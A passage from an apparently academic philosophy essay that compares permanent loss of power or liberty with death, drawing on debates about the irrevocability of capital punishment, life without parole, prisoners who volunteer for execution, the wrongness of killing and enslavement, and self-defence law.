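Permanence might also matter because it leaves no chance to put things right. Philosophers have mostly discussed this in connection with the death penalty. John Stuart Mill, then a member of Parliament, defended execution for the worst murders in his 1868 *Speech In Favor of Capital Punishment*. He admitted the weight of one objection, that if a court executes an innocent person, "the mistake can never be corrected" and nobody can compensate the victim. Mill thought English courts made such mistakes extremely rarely, partly because judges and juries took more care when they knew they could not undo an error.

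The philosopher Michael Davis denied in 1984 that irrevocability sets execution apart from other punishments. Yost (2011) sets out Davis's argument in *The Irrevocability of Capital Punishment*. Davis distinguished two senses in which a state might revoke a punishment. *Absolute* revocation would put the victim back in exactly her previous condition. No state can do this for someone it has executed, or for someone who has wrongly spent a month in prison, because nobody can give her the month back. *Substantial* revocation requires only generous compensation. The state must either do everything in its power to make up for the wrong, or do enough that the victim would say "that would make it worth it".

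Davis thought a state could compensate even the dead, because people have interests that outlive them. Yost gives the example of a father who works two factory jobs to pay for his daughter's education. He already has a fatal illness when the state executes him for a murder he did not commit. The state later discovers its mistake, announces his innocence everywhere and pays his daughter a million dollars. If he cared about her future more than anything else, he might have thought the exchange worthwhile.

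Critics object that nobody is left to receive the benefit. George Pitcher had answered a similar objection about harm. In his example, a philosopher dies before anyone reads his life's work, and a spiteful neighbour then burns it. Pitcher held that the fire harms the philosopher as he was while alive, because it makes it true that his work was going to come to nothing. Other philosophers reply that an event can harm or benefit someone only if it changes her body or mind. Yost considers the question unsettled.

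Yost's own answer to Davis, which doesn't depend on this, is that compensation is only part of what a state owes people it has wrongly punished. A state could pay an innocent man a fortune and still keep him in jail, and nobody would say it had revoked his punishment. It must also stop the wrong and give him back control over his life, meaning the ability to direct his actions towards his own aims. A state can return control to a prisoner but not to a dead man, so execution is always irrevocable and ordinary imprisonment is not.

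Cholbi, in *Capital Punishment*, doubts that the difference is so sharp, and gives the example of Iwao Hakamada, a Japanese boxer whom a court sentenced to death for murder in 1968. The authorities never executed him, but they held him for more than 45 years before releasing him in 2014. By then he had missed most of what he might have done with his adult life, including having normal relationships with his family and friends, and had developed a psychotic illness probably caused by his imprisonment. Cholbi thinks that giving an old man control over his few remaining years hardly restores the control he would have had over his life as a whole.

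A court acquitted Hakamada in 2024 after finding that the evidence against him had been fabricated. Malay Mail (2025) reported that he received 217,362,500 yen, about $1.4 million, or 12,500 yen for each day in detention. His lawyer called the case "a mistake that cannot be atoned for with 200 million yen", according to The Independent's *Japan's longest-serving death row inmate wins record £1m after wrongful conviction* (2025).

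Redress can also come too late for a prisoner who was not executed. Asada and Lau (2026) report in *A man was jailed for murder* that Hiromu Sakahara won a retrial in Japan 15 years after his death. If Davis is right, the decision may have done Sakahara some good because he had longed for it, but it could not give him control over anything.

Cholbi is right that Hakamada could never get his lost decades back, but Yost is right that release gave him a chance to control his future, which a dead man can't have. A permanently disempowered person never regains that control, so permanent disempowerment is much more like death than an ordinary prison sentence is. Yost thinks a state must give this control back, so by his standard her loss is as irrevocable as an execution. He allows that some punishments short of death are irrevocable, such as long solitary confinement and torture that leave a person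 unable to direct her own life.

Davis's standard gives a different answer for some people. If the ward's rulers made her very rich, she might say losing her vote had been worth it, just as Hare's Camaicans would rather be well-fed slaves. On Davis's view, her rulers would then have made up for her loss, while on Yost's she would be like the innocent man who receives a fortune but stays in jail.

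### A reason for caution

Cholbi has a further objection to treating irrevocability as a measure of harm. He compares a very harmful punishment that a state could revoke with a much less harmful one that it could not. If the state revokes the harsher punishment, the milder one may well turn out to be worse. But if the harsher punishment is never revoked, its victim suffers the greater harm, and the possibility of revoking it makes no difference. Cholbi thinks that people who disagree are confusing how bad a harm is with whether anyone may impose it. Courts make mistakes, so they may have good reason to avoid punishments they can't correct, but that doesn't make those punishments worse for the people who receive them.

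Mill's speech illustrates the distinction. He held that death is the punishment that nobody can correct, but he thought a lifetime of hard labour, which he called a "living tomb", was far crueller. Yost's argument against the death penalty in *The Impermissibility of Execution* is likewise about what states may do. He says he is "not entirely sold" on arguments that execution is wrong in itself, but he argues that states may not use it because they could never give a wrongly executed person the compensation they would owe her.

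The same distinction applies to giving up political power. Suppose a society could hand all its decisions to a ruler who seems wise and kind, and this would probably make everyone slightly better off. Citizens might reasonably try it if they could take the power back, but if they could not, they would have a strong reason to refuse, because they could be wrong about the ruler. If the ruler did turn out to be wise and kind, though, being unable to remove him would not make their daily lives any worse, even if on Pettit's view they would still be unfree.

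Even if, contrary to Cholbi's view, an irreversible loss is worse in itself, this wouldn't put the ward's or the subject's claim above a claim against death, because death is irreversible too. As with Kamm's insult factors, adding the same amount to every loss would bring the claims closer in proportion without changing their order. The captive's loss is greater than the loss from death because her years are bad, and permanence only ensures that she has to live through all of them.

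### How would anyone know?

Nobody can observe that a loss is permanent, because permanence depends on what happens later. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against inferring it from poor odds, since a low chance of recovery is not irreversible loss, just as a low chance of survival is not extinction. They therefore separate how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it for good. Two populations could be equally powerless today while only one still has institutions through which it could recover.

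It takes much less evidence to show that one person has permanently lost power than to show that humanity has, because her loss is permanent if it lasts the rest of her life, while humanity's must last for the entire future. If a dictatorship falls after sixty years, historians will call it temporary, but a woman who was 40 when it began will probably have died under it. Predicting that a government will last another forty years is also easier than predicting that it will last forever.

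Even these predictions often fail. In 1845, many American slaves had good reason to think that slavery would outlast them, but it ended twenty years later. Past rulers have grown old, quarrelled over the succession and depended on the people they ruled for work and soldiers. The fall of their regimes is weaker evidence that a government with none of these weaknesses would fall too. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions will rely less on people as AI replaces their work, people would lose one of their main reasons for hope.

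Even a small doubt that captivity is permanent can greatly change the expected value of the captive's future. If she has a 0.5% chance of release at the end of each year, and free years are worth 8 units to her, that value rises from −80 to about −43. This removes nearly half of the amount by which her fate is worse than death, though most people would not call such a chance realistic. Doubt matters less when captivity is much worse. If each of her captive years was worth −10, her future would be worth −400 without release, and she would need a 74% chance of going free after ten years to raise it to zero.

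An agent choosing between preventing a death and preventing captivity should take these chances into account. She can be sure that the death is permanent, but rarely that the captivity is. She will overestimate the captive's claim if she treats probable permanence as certain, and underestimate it if she assumes, as bystanders to oppression often do, that the captivity will somehow end.

Doubt can also strengthen a claim against subjugation, because the subject's conditions may not stay tolerable even though her lack of power is permanent. Suppose that after ten years her rulers might reduce her to the captive's condition for the remaining thirty. Her future would then be worth 40 − 60 = −20 units instead of 160. If the chance of this is *r*, the expected value of her future is 160 − 180*r*, which is positive as long as *r* is below about 89%. A one in three chance would lower the expected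 value to 100 units and raise her expected loss from 240 to 300, three-quarters of what she would lose by dying.

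## Life imprisonment compared with execution

Legislators and judges weigh lasting loss of liberty against death when they decide how to punish the worst crimes. In many places the main alternative to execution is life imprisonment without parole, which usually means the prisoner will die in custody. Most people think execution is the harsher punishment. If they are right, and the reason is that death is worse than captivity, then even a claim against lifelong captivity may be weaker than a claim against death.

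### The Ultimate Thesis

Cholbi uses "Ultimate Thesis" for the view that death is "the most severe type of punishment that societies may permissibly consider imposing". The thesis allows that a state could do something worse, such as torturing someone for years before killing him. It also allows for exceptions, such as a prisoner whose illness is so painful that death would be a relief. Both sides in the capital punishment debate tend to accept the thesis. Opponents often argue that execution is too severe for any decent society, while many supporters argue that the worst murderers deserve it because nothing else is severe enough.

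A defender of the thesis has to show that execution is worse than what the prisoner would otherwise face, not just that it is terrible. Cholbi takes the alternative to be life in prison with no possibility of release. He thinks most of the usual arguments fail this test, including the argument that death is irrevocable.

One such argument is that execution is a bad way to die. The political scientist Austin Sarat estimated that executioners botched about 3% of American executions between 1890 and 2010. Even a painless execution is humiliating, because officials choose when, where and how the prisoner dies. Cholbi replies that most executions go as planned, and that someone who dies of old age in prison doesn't choose his surroundings either. Such a prisoner escapes the great indignity of execution, but guards watch and search him for decades longer.

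Another argument is that execution is worse because death is bad. Epicurus would deny that death is bad. On the deprivation account, execution deprives a young man of a great deal if he would have had a decent life in prison, but perhaps of nothing if he would have grown old there, ill and alone. Cholbi calls the implications perverse, because execution becomes a milder punishment as a state makes its prisons worse. He concludes that, on this account, execution would often benefit the prisoner, so the Ultimate Thesis appears false even as a generalisation.

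That conclusion holds only if many prisoners' lives are worse than no life at all, not just hard. Cholbi points to the loss of close relationships, meaningful work and contact with nature, and to the chronic illnesses of ageing prisoners. These are serious harms, but patients with locked-in syndrome have lost many of the same things and often say they are happy. Cholbi also admits that little is known about prison conditions in some of the countries that execute the most people.

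A third argument is that a death sentence expresses stronger condemnation, because it implies that the offender has no place in society, not even in a cell. But a court that imprisons someone until he dies also implies that he can never return to society. Cholbi thinks a lifetime of hard labour or forced medical experiments could express at least as much contempt, by treating the offender as a resource. He adds that people probably see a death sentence as stronger condemnation because they already think death is the worse punishment, in which case the condemnation can't explain why death is worse.

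### Living with a known death

Cholbi's own defence of the thesis concerns the time before an execution. Most people know they will die but seldom think about it, and have only a hazy idea of when or how. The anthropologist Ernest Becker argued in 1973 that much of human culture helps people manage their terror of death. Cholbi thinks this "death denial" is partly good for us, because it leaves us free to care about other things.

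A condemned prisoner can't easily put his death out of his mind. He lives on death row, often in solitary confinement. Courts may postpone his execution several times, and in the United States he may wait for decades. Dying people can benefit from a short period in which everyone acknowledges that they are dying, because it lets them settle their affairs and say goodbye. But Cholbi argues that a condemned prisoner may have to live this way for much of his life, with few chances to see the people who matter to him.

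Solitary confinement causes some of this harm, and it would also be bad for a prisoner who wasn't facing execution. But the dread is a further harm, and a prisoner can suffer it even if the execution never takes place. Cholbi imagines a man who spends twenty years appealing against a death sentence and then goes free. He has still suffered the dread in full.

A woman of 40 who dies in an accident she never saw coming has felt no such dread. So even if Cholbi's defence succeeds, it can't show that death as such is worse than lifelong captivity. It could strengthen the claim of someone who would know for years that she was going to die, or of a captive whose captors kept threatening to kill her.

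Suppose a man of 40 will either spend forty years in prison or spend twenty years on death row before his execution. If each year in prison is worth −2 units to him, as it is for the captive, a life sentence gives him a future worth −80, and death row without any dread of execution gives him one worth −40. Execution is then the worse sentence only if dread makes each year on death row worse by more than 2 further units. If he died without warning at 40, he would avoid all these years, and his future would be worth zero. But if prison years were worth living, execution would be worse for him even without the dread, because he would have fewer of them.

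Cholbi doubts that anyone can say how much the dread matters. He imagines a condemned man who can appeal but can win a life sentence at best. Cholbi thinks the man could rationally use every appeal, to escape the terror of execution, or rationally stop, because he would find a lifetime in prison too hard. Cholbi concludes that the Ultimate Thesis may be false, but that if it is true, the dread is an essential part of the reason.

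### How courts rank the two

American courts have treated execution as a separate category of punishment since the 1970s, a doctrine known as "death is different". In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), which struck down the death penalty laws then in force, Justice William Brennan called death unusual "in its pain, in its finality, and in its enormity". Justice Potter Stewart wrote that it differs from other punishments "not in degree but in kind".

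The Supreme Court went further in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), saying that death differs more from life imprisonment than a hundred-year sentence does from a sentence of a year or two (quoted in Sassi 2023, *Is life without parole 'the new death penalty'?*). This is hard to accept as a comparison of how much prisoners lose. Suppose a man of 40 has forty years left, and a free year is worth 10 units to him and a year in prison is worth *v*. He would lose 40*v* more from execution than from life imprisonment. He would lose 38(10 − *v*) more from life imprisonment, which for him is the same as a hundred-year sentence, than from two years in prison. The first difference is larger only if *v* is more than about 4.9, which is nearly half the value of a free year.

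But the court was comparing the finality of the two sentences, and used the difference to justify greater care in death penalty cases. Plante's *The Civil Death Penalty* describes some of the resulting safeguards. A jury that convicts someone of a capital crime must consider the sentence at a separate stage, and no law may make death the automatic penalty. Life without parole requires no separate stage and is mandatory for some crimes. Partly for this reason, Plante argues that life without parole is now more "cruel and unusual" than the death penalty. But weaker safeguards mainly show that courts are more likely to impose a life sentence wrongly, not that the sentence is harder to live through.

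The court has also distinguished life sentences with the possibility of parole from those without it. In *Rummel v. Estelle* (1980), it upheld a life sentence for a man whose three frauds totalled about $229. Three years later, in *Solem v. Helm*, it struck down a sentence of life without parole for passing a bad cheque. It called this sentence "far more severe" than Rummel's, because Rummel could hope for parole and Helm only for clemency.

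In *Graham v. Florida* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held that states may not impose life without parole for crimes other than homicide committed by people under 18. It reasoned that the sentence shares features with a death sentence that no other sentence has, because it takes away a person's most basic liberties with almost no hope of getting them back. But it still regarded death as more severe. In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), it relied on the same similarity to ban mandatory life without parole for juveniles who had committed homicide.

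Sassi describes these decisions as timid openings, confined to juveniles, and warns against treating life without parole as the same as execution. People who call life without parole a slow death penalty may overlook the life that comes before the death, including how some prisoners change for the better. They also make it harder to persuade a government to give up executions, since life without parole is the usual replacement.

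### Prisoners who choose execution

Michael Selsor, whom Oklahoma sentenced to death in 1976 and executed in 2012, saw little difference between execution and life imprisonment. He told an interviewer, "one you kill me now, the other one you kill me later".

Some death row prisoners, whom lawyers call volunteers, drop their appeals to be executed sooner. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Death Sentenced Prisoners Volunteer for Execution at Ten Times Civilian Suicide Rate*, American authorities executed 165 volunteers between 1977 and October 2024, about one in ten of all the people executed. Defence lawyers report that nearly everyone on death row considers volunteering at some point, but that most change their minds.

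The centre puts the rate at about 137 volunteers a year for every 100,000 people on death row, compared with a suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 in the general population. This comparison overstates the effect of a death sentence, because nearly everyone on death row is male and men are more likely to kill themselves. Among white men, who make up 84% of volunteers, the suicide rate in the general population is about 24 per 100,000. The suicide rate on death row is about 130 per 100,000. If the death-row rates of volunteering and suicide stayed the same for twenty years, about 5% of prisoners would volunteer or kill themselves, though more might do so if the authorities made it easier.

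*Criminals Get All the Rights* (Rountree, 2015) compared all 31 volunteers whom Texas had executed, prisoners who had given up their appeals, with 73 similar prisoners who had pursued theirs. Many volunteers had more than one reason. About 61% said that execution was a fitting punishment for them, and about 52% objected to being in prison at all, while only 16% complained about the conditions.

Several prisoners who volunteered for execution explained that they didn't want to live without a future outside prison. *Volunteers for Execution* (Rountree, 2014) reports that James Porter told an appeal court he would rather die than spend his life in prison with no chance of release. He wrote that he might have felt differently if he could have got out while still young enough to enjoy life. Jerome Butler, who was 57, expected to be in his seventies when he was released, and asked whether he was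 supposed to live under a bridge.

Robert South had something close to a direct choice between death and life imprisonment. *Killing the Willing* (2005), by his lawyer John Blume, describes the case. South would almost certainly have won a new sentencing trial, and a life sentence seemed within reach, but he dropped his appeals. Blume thought this was suicidal but not irrational, and opposed it in court. A judge found South competent to decide, and South was executed. But he also had a brain tumour that caused severe headaches, and daily flashbacks to childhood abuse, so his choice shows little about how he would have compared life in prison with death if he had been well.

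People serving life sentences have sometimes asked for death too. In 2007, about 300 Italian prisoners signed a letter asking Italy's president to bring back the death penalty for them. They were protesting against life sentences, so they may not all have wanted to die. Plante quotes American prisoners who wished the state had killed them, including a man who said after thirteen years that "death is the only end". The quotations come from a report by the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against such sentences. About 50,000 Americans are serving life without parole, and most go on living. Some start self-help groups or tutor younger prisoners.

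### What these choices show

If volunteers choose death because they are depressed, their choices may be better evidence about depression than about prison. The Death Penalty Information Center found that 87% of volunteers had a history of mental illness, substance abuse or both. Its earlier summary, *Research Examines Those Who Volunteer for Execution*, reports that at least 30 of the 93 volunteers up to 2003 had attempted suicide.

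But mental illness is common among people on death row who don't volunteer. In Rountree's Texas study, 55% of volunteers had a record of depression, compared with 42% of a smaller group of 38 prisoners who had kept up their appeals. The real difference is probably larger, because Rountree deliberately looked for people with such histories when choosing the smaller group. Court files are also incomplete, and volunteers have a reason to hide mental illness, since a judge must find them competent before they can drop their appeals.

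A prisoner can be legally competent to choose death even if depression influenced the decision. In *Rumbaugh v. Procunier* (1985), a federal appeals court accepted that severe depression might have contributed to a prisoner's wish to die, but let him go ahead because he understood his situation and could reason about it. Rountree points out that Oregon's assisted dying law is much stricter. It excludes patients whose depression impairs their judgement, and applies only to people doctors expect to die within six months.

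A depressed prisoner may be right that he will never leave prison, and prison may have made him depressed. His prediction of how he will feel is less reliable. During their trials or soon afterwards, many of the Texas volunteers wanted to die, though they could not yet have known whether they would adapt. Prisoners in general are also most likely to kill themselves during this period.

The volunteers also believed they deserved execution, so their choice may show what they thought was just rather than which fate they thought was worse. A man who accepts death as a punishment may think that life in prison would be better for him but that he has no right to it. An innocent captive would have no such reason to prefer death.

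Bad conditions also complicate the evidence, although few Texas volunteers gave them as a reason. Someone who volunteers for execution may be trying to escape the isolation and dread of death row, and might have accepted a life sentence in an ordinary prison. Scott Dozier, who spent years trying to make Nevada execute him, said he would "rather be dead than do this", meaning life on death row.

The choices of prisoners who appeal their death sentences are just as hard to interpret, because an appeal can win more than a life sentence. According to the Death Penalty Information Center (2026), at least 202 people sentenced to death in the United States since 1973 have been exonerated. Others win a shorter sentence or a new trial. On the figures used earlier for a captive who might go free after ten years, a prisoner with more than a 27% chance of release has reason to keep appealing, even if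 he thinks life in prison is worse than death.

Many death row prisoners who appeal have little hope of release but a good chance of avoiding execution. Rountree cites a study that found that courts identified serious errors in 68% of American death penalty cases between 1973 and 1995. Prisoners who keep appealing therefore often stand to gain a life sentence, and most seem to want one. This is some evidence that life in prison is usually better than death for the prisoner, though fear of dying or loyalty to relatives could also explain the choice. People serving life without parole provide slightly better evidence, because most of them go on living with no execution to fear and little prospect of release.

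### Should prisoners be allowed to choose?

If prisoners differ this much, a state could let each of them choose between life imprisonment and execution. In *Life Sentence or Death Penalty?*, Saracino (2026) proposes that countries without the death penalty should let people sentenced to life without parole choose execution when they are convicted. He argues that this would give them more autonomy and save money, without damaging anything else that most people value about criminal justice.

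In a 1999 article on suicide, the philosopher David Velleman objected to choosing death for the sake of autonomy. He wrote that someone who does this treats himself "like a stick of dynamite", which fulfils its nature by blowing itself up. He uses his autonomy once and destroys it. A prisoner who lives on can keep making choices, even if they are small.

Saracino replies that the number of choices matters less than their significance. He compares a 100-year-old man who was born into slavery and chooses each day between gruel and bread with a criminal who has lived as he liked until 60 and then chooses death over life in prison. The slave has made far more choices, but few people would call him more autonomous.

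The example shows that counting choices is a poor way to measure autonomy. But the criminal seems more autonomous mainly because of his sixty years of freedom, which he would have had whether or not he chose to die. A fairer test would compare two men of 60 with the same past, one of whom chooses death while the other spends twenty years in prison reading, writing to his children and deciding what to believe. It is much less obvious that the man who chooses death is more autonomous. Saracino argues more convincingly that forcing someone to live for the sake of his small future choices overrides the choice that matters most to him.

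Saracino also claims that the extra option can't reduce anyone's autonomy, since a prisoner who wants to live can ignore it. But a prisoner who could choose to die might have to justify staying alive to himself, to his victims' families or to a state that would save money by his death. Saracino assumes that the prisoner isn't coerced, but he counts only force or the threat of force as coercion, so his assumption doesn't rule out this kind of pressure.

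Another objection is that innocent people might be killed. Saracino answers that a prisoner who chooses death knowingly gives up his chance of exoneration, and that even an innocent man might reasonably prefer to die than to wait for it. Critics might also worry that offenders could escape the punishment they deserve. He answers that most people consider death the harsher sentence. This answer relies on the Ultimate Thesis being widely accepted, not on its being true. He would eventually like to abolish life imprisonment as well, and hopes that if some prisoners chose death, the public would see how severe a life sentence is.

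His proposal doesn't require anyone to decide which fate is worse in general. The agent in the opening example can't leave the decision to one person in this way, because the two fates threaten different people. Each could say which fate she would choose for herself, but their answers wouldn't settle whose loss is greater.

### How prisoners differ from disempowered people

Most prisoners are guilty. A murderer may lose as much by life imprisonment as an innocent woman loses in captivity, but he has a weaker complaint if he deserves some of that loss. If he deserves life imprisonment and execution equally, his guilt doesn't affect the comparison between them. But it does make people's willingness to imprison murderers for life weak evidence of how bad captivity is for the innocent.

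Prisoners also live apart from a society that is otherwise free. In *The Society of Captives* (1958), the sociologist Gresham Sykes listed what they lose, including liberty, goods and services, autonomy, and safety from other inmates. The subject shares only some of these losses, while the captive could suffer all of them and more. The subject's life should therefore usually be better than a prisoner's, and evidence that prisoners want to live supports placing her above zero.

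The free society outside can also help prisoners. They have lawyers, and judges can order prisons to treat them better. If the same rulers controlled everyone, nobody outside could help the subject or the captive in this way. But the subject and the captive would not have to watch the rest of the world go on without them, as prisoners do.

The law may change while a prisoner is still alive. *Furman* overturned death sentences across the United States, and *Graham* opened the possibility of release to people who had expected to die in prison for crimes they committed as teenagers. Hoyle and Miao's *Thinking Beyond Death Penalty Abolitionist Reform* lists Brazil, Norway and Portugal among the countries that prohibit indefinite life sentences, and notes that the International Criminal Court must review even a sentence for genocide after 25 years. A prisoner serving life without parole can reasonably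 hope that his own country will one day adopt a similar rule, but a captive of rulers whom nobody could remove could hope only that they would change their minds.

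## Enslavement and killing as wrongs

Killers and slaveholders wrong their victims as well as causing them a loss, and a wrong can be grave even when the loss is small. If enslaving someone were as grave a wrong as killing her, a comfortable slave might have as strong a complaint against her master as a murdered woman has against her killer, even though the slave had lost far less.

### Is every killing equally wrong?

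McMahan (1995), in *Killing and Equality*, imagines two soldiers who enter a village. One shoots a man of 20, called Young, and the other shoots a man of 90, called Old, who would have died within weeks or months. Young loses decades more life than Old, yet most people think the two killings are equally wrong, and McMahan agrees. He thinks the same about killing a rich man and a poor one, or a gifted, cheerful man and a dull, depressive one.

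He later named this view the Equal Wrongness Thesis. It holds that the moral objection to killing a person doesn't vary with how much the victim loses, or with the victim's age, intelligence, temperament or popularity. It applies only to killings that are otherwise alike, so it doesn't equate murder with self-defence or with killing someone who has freely consented.

McMahan considers two ways the belief that the killings are equally wrong might be mistaken. People might be judging the soldiers' characters instead of their acts. To test this, he supposes that the soldier who shoots Young enjoys it, while the one who shoots Old hates doing it and gives in only because he fears ridicule. He still finds the acts equally wrong. Or both acts might be so terrible that people overlook the difference between them. But if the wrong depended on how much the victim loses, killing a man with a few weeks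 to live would not be terrible.

McMahan holds that all persons have equal worth, and that killing a person against his will is wrong because it fails to respect that worth. On his view, how wrong it is to kill an animal depends on how much the animal loses, but beings with sufficiently developed minds are also owed respect. He admits that this creates a problem about children, whose minds develop gradually but who seem to go from being owed no respect to being owed full respect.

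The thesis has practical consequences. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court overturned a law letting the state shoot down hijacked passenger planes to stop terrorists from using them as weapons. The passengers would almost certainly have died soon anyway, but the court held that human life is equally protected however long it will last.

Karhu rejects the thesis in *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong*. Karhu argues that killing a woman a month before she would have died is as wrong as knocking her unconscious for that month, since she loses the same conscious life either way. Knocking her out for her last month is also as wrong as doing so for a month in the middle of her life. If all killings are equally wrong, then killing someone with fifty good years left is no worse than knocking someone out for a month, which is absurd.

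Karhu defends the claim about timing with an example involving two drugs. Calvin has lived for 500 months and Dylan for 999, and both will live to 1,000 months. A poisoner gives Dylan a fast drug that immediately knocks him out for his last month. He gives Calvin a slow drug that does nothing for about forty years and then knocks him out for his last month too. These acts seem equally wrong. The poisoner also gives the fast drug to Calvin's twin, Caleb, who loses the coming month. That seems as wrong as poisoning Calvin, and therefore as wrong as poisoning Dylan.

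Karhu also has to show that nothing about death makes killing worse than causing a coma that lasts until death. One feature that might make it worse is that death can't be reversed. Karhu imagines a drug that could revive the victim, but its only owner will certainly never use it. A killer who knows this acts no less wrongly than he would if the drug had never existed. The same seems true of subjugation. A coup leader who subjugates a woman doesn't wrong her less because some later ruler could free her, if he knows that none ever will.

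People who accept the thesis can reply that, even without it, Karhu's premises imply that killing a man with a month to live is no worse than drugging a healthy man for a month, which many people will find almost as hard to believe. They could reject the premise that equates killing with a permanent coma, but they would then have to explain what a victim gains by lying unconscious until he dies. Even if Karhu is right, a smaller loss need not make the wrong proportionally smaller, since drugging someone for a month is a serious violation even if she would have spent the month bored.

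### Is every enslavement equally wrong?

A parallel thesis about slavery would be that enslaving one person is as wrong as enslaving another, however much each loses. A contented slave would then have as strong a complaint against her master as a miserable slave has against hers.

Burri (2015), in *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, gives this idea some support. Following Kamm, she argues that rights against interference mark each person as someone who is owed respect and has the final say over what happens to her, and that preventing harm is not their main purpose. A master takes that say from his slave whether or not she minds.

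But McMahan suggests that the size of a harm stops mattering only when an act causes death. He changes the example so that one soldier inflicts ten minutes of moderate pain on a villager and the other inflicts an hour of agony. Both soldiers fail to respect their victims, but the second clearly does something worse. Slavery usually doesn't cause death, so the miserable slave may well be the victim of a greater wrong.

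Some of her misery, though, may come from beatings and hunger, which are wrongs in addition to her enslavement. It would be fairer to compare two masters who treat their slaves identically, one of whom owns a woman who is cheerful by temperament. It is hard to see why her cheerfulness should make him less guilty than the other master.

The length of the enslavement, by contrast, does affect how wrong it is, as an argument like Karhu's shows. Suppose one woman is enslaved at 79 and another at 20, and both die in slavery at 80. If all enslavements are equally wrong, these two are equally wrong. But enslaving a woman for the last year of her life is surely no worse than enslaving a woman of 40 for a year and then letting her go. So enslaving someone for one year and then freeing her would have to be as wrong as enslaving someone for sixty, which is hard to believe. This argument is stronger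 than Karhu's own because it compares only cases of slavery.

A more modest thesis is still defensible. For each year of slavery, a contented slave may be wronged as much as an unhappy one whose master treats her the same way. If so, the subject's rulers cannot excuse themselves by pointing out that she has adapted. The ward's complaint is weaker in this respect, because she still has the final say over most of her own life. Her rulers disrespect her by denying her an equal say in society, but they don't treat her as theirs to direct.

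None of this settles whether enslaving a person is as wrong as killing her. McMahan suggests that annihilating a person against his will may be the ultimate failure of respect. One could reply that slavery is more insulting. Bazargan-Forward (2018), in *Dignity, Self-Respect, and Bloodless Invasions*, contrasts an assassin, who may know that her victim has a right to live, with a racist who kills partly because he thinks his victim is not a full person. The racist's crime seems worse. Slaveholders have often seen their slaves the same way, so slavery might express more contempt than an ordinary murder. But slavery should be compared with a racist murder, which expresses the same contempt and also ends the victim's life.

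Even a clear answer would matter mainly to people tempted to kill or enslave. McMahan thinks a bystander who could stop only one of the two soldiers should save Young because Young has more to lose, even though the killings are equally wrong. He applies similar reasoning to a runaway train that will kill hundreds of people unless a bystander diverts it onto one of two side tracks, with Young trapped on one and Old on the other. It is permissible to divert the train, and it seems better to send it towards Old. Likewise, someone who must choose between preventing a murder and preventing an enslavement has good reason to compare what the two victims would lose.

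### Why slavery has no exceptions

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty adopted in 1966, forbids states to take life "arbitrarily". This allows killing in self-defence and the death penalty in countries that still have it. Someone might infer that slavery is worse than death, since the treaty's ban on slavery has no exceptions.

The inference compares a broad category with a narrow one. Killing includes every way of taking a life, justified or not, while slavery is an especially unjust way of taking someone's liberty. Killing is better compared with taking away liberty in general, which the covenant sometimes allows. It forbids arbitrary detention but not all detention, and it exempts military service and some prison work from its ban on forced labour. Slavery is better compared with arbitrary killing, and states may not permit either, even in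 an emergency. They may suspend the right to vote in an emergency, so the covenant protects what the ward has lost less strictly than it protects life.

Even if one of the two prohibitions were stricter, that wouldn't show which victim loses more. Torture is the standard example. Pomona College's *Shue on Torture* presents a puzzle made up of three claims: killing is permissible in a justified war, torture harms its victim less than killing him would, and torture is not permissible even in a justified war. Under the United Nations Convention Against Torture, no "exceptional circumstances", including war, can justify torture.

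Henry Shue (1978) argues in *Torture* that torture is in one important respect morally worse than killing in combat, even if killing is the greater harm. A soldier in battle can fight back, but the torturer's victim is already defenceless, so killing in combat can satisfy a moral constraint that torture cannot. The greater harm can therefore sometimes have a justification that the lesser harm lacks.

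Shue's constraint is questionable because soldiers at war may bomb sleeping enemies. But the general point holds if anything besides the amount of harm affects whether an act is permissible, and with slavery something clearly does. People sometimes have to kill an attacker or lock him up to stop him, but they never have to own him. Lawmakers can ban slavery completely without leaving anyone unable to defend herself, which they couldn't do with killing.

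Some people would reject the puzzle's premise that killing is the greater harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Torture* mentions the belief that losing one's autonomy is a greater evil than losing one's life. Anyone who holds this belief has a reason to rank the subject's claim above a claim against death, but needs an argument for the belief that doesn't start from the strictness of the law.

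### Killing to escape captivity

The law of self-defence seems to offer a more direct comparison. A defender's response must be proportionate, so she may not inflict harm that is too great relative to the wrongful harm she prevents. As Bazargan-Forward notes, nobody may kill an attacker to avoid a painful pinch, even if killing is the only way to avoid it. The harms that people *may* kill to avoid are therefore presumably very serious.

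The *Model Penal Code* is a model statute that the American Law Institute wrote for US states. Section 3.04 permits deadly force only when the defender believes she needs it to protect herself against death, serious bodily harm, kidnapping or rape. The *Pennsylvania Crimes Code* contains almost the same list. Both lists include kidnapping, so losing one's liberty appears comparable to losing one's life.

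The list doesn't show that the two losses are equal. An attacker is responsible for the danger, so a defender may do him more harm than he would have done her. Suppose she may do up to *k* times as much. If he is 40 and has 40 free years ahead of him, he loses 400 units by being killed, so she may kill him to prevent any loss of at least 400/*k* units.

| Harm she may inflict, as a multiple of the harm she prevents | Smallest loss that justifies killing | Who could kill to prevent her own loss |
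|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | The captive |
| 3 | About 133 | The captive and the subject |
| 5 | 80 | The captive, the subject and the ward |

If the right multiple is five, a woman who would lose 80 units has the same permission to kill as one who would lose 400. The permission shows only that each woman's loss is above the threshold. Serious bodily harm is on the list too, and few people think that losing a hand is as bad as dying. Kidnapping may be on the list partly because kidnappers sometimes kill.

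The same section contains a rule that favours life over liberty. A person may not use deadly force if she knows she can avoid it in complete safety by retreating or by obeying a demand not to do something she has no duty to do. She need not retreat from her home or, usually, her workplace. Hawaii adopted much the same rules. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-304*, the aim of preventing deaths outweighs a person's right to act exactly as she likes.

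Bazargan-Forward describes a villain who points a pistol at someone and threatens to shoot if she votes. If she has no legal duty to vote and would be completely safe at home, the code would require her to stay there instead of killing him. The rule covers only demands to refrain from acting. So it would count against a ward who killed to keep her vote, but not against a subject who killed because her rulers ordered her to work for them.

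These rules assume that a functioning state will deal with the wrongdoer afterwards. The Hawaii commentary, for example, recommends giving up disputed property and going to court to recover it. If rulers whom no court can hold accountable are about to take away a woman's vote for life, she stands to lose much more than someone who misses one election.

### The bloodless invasion

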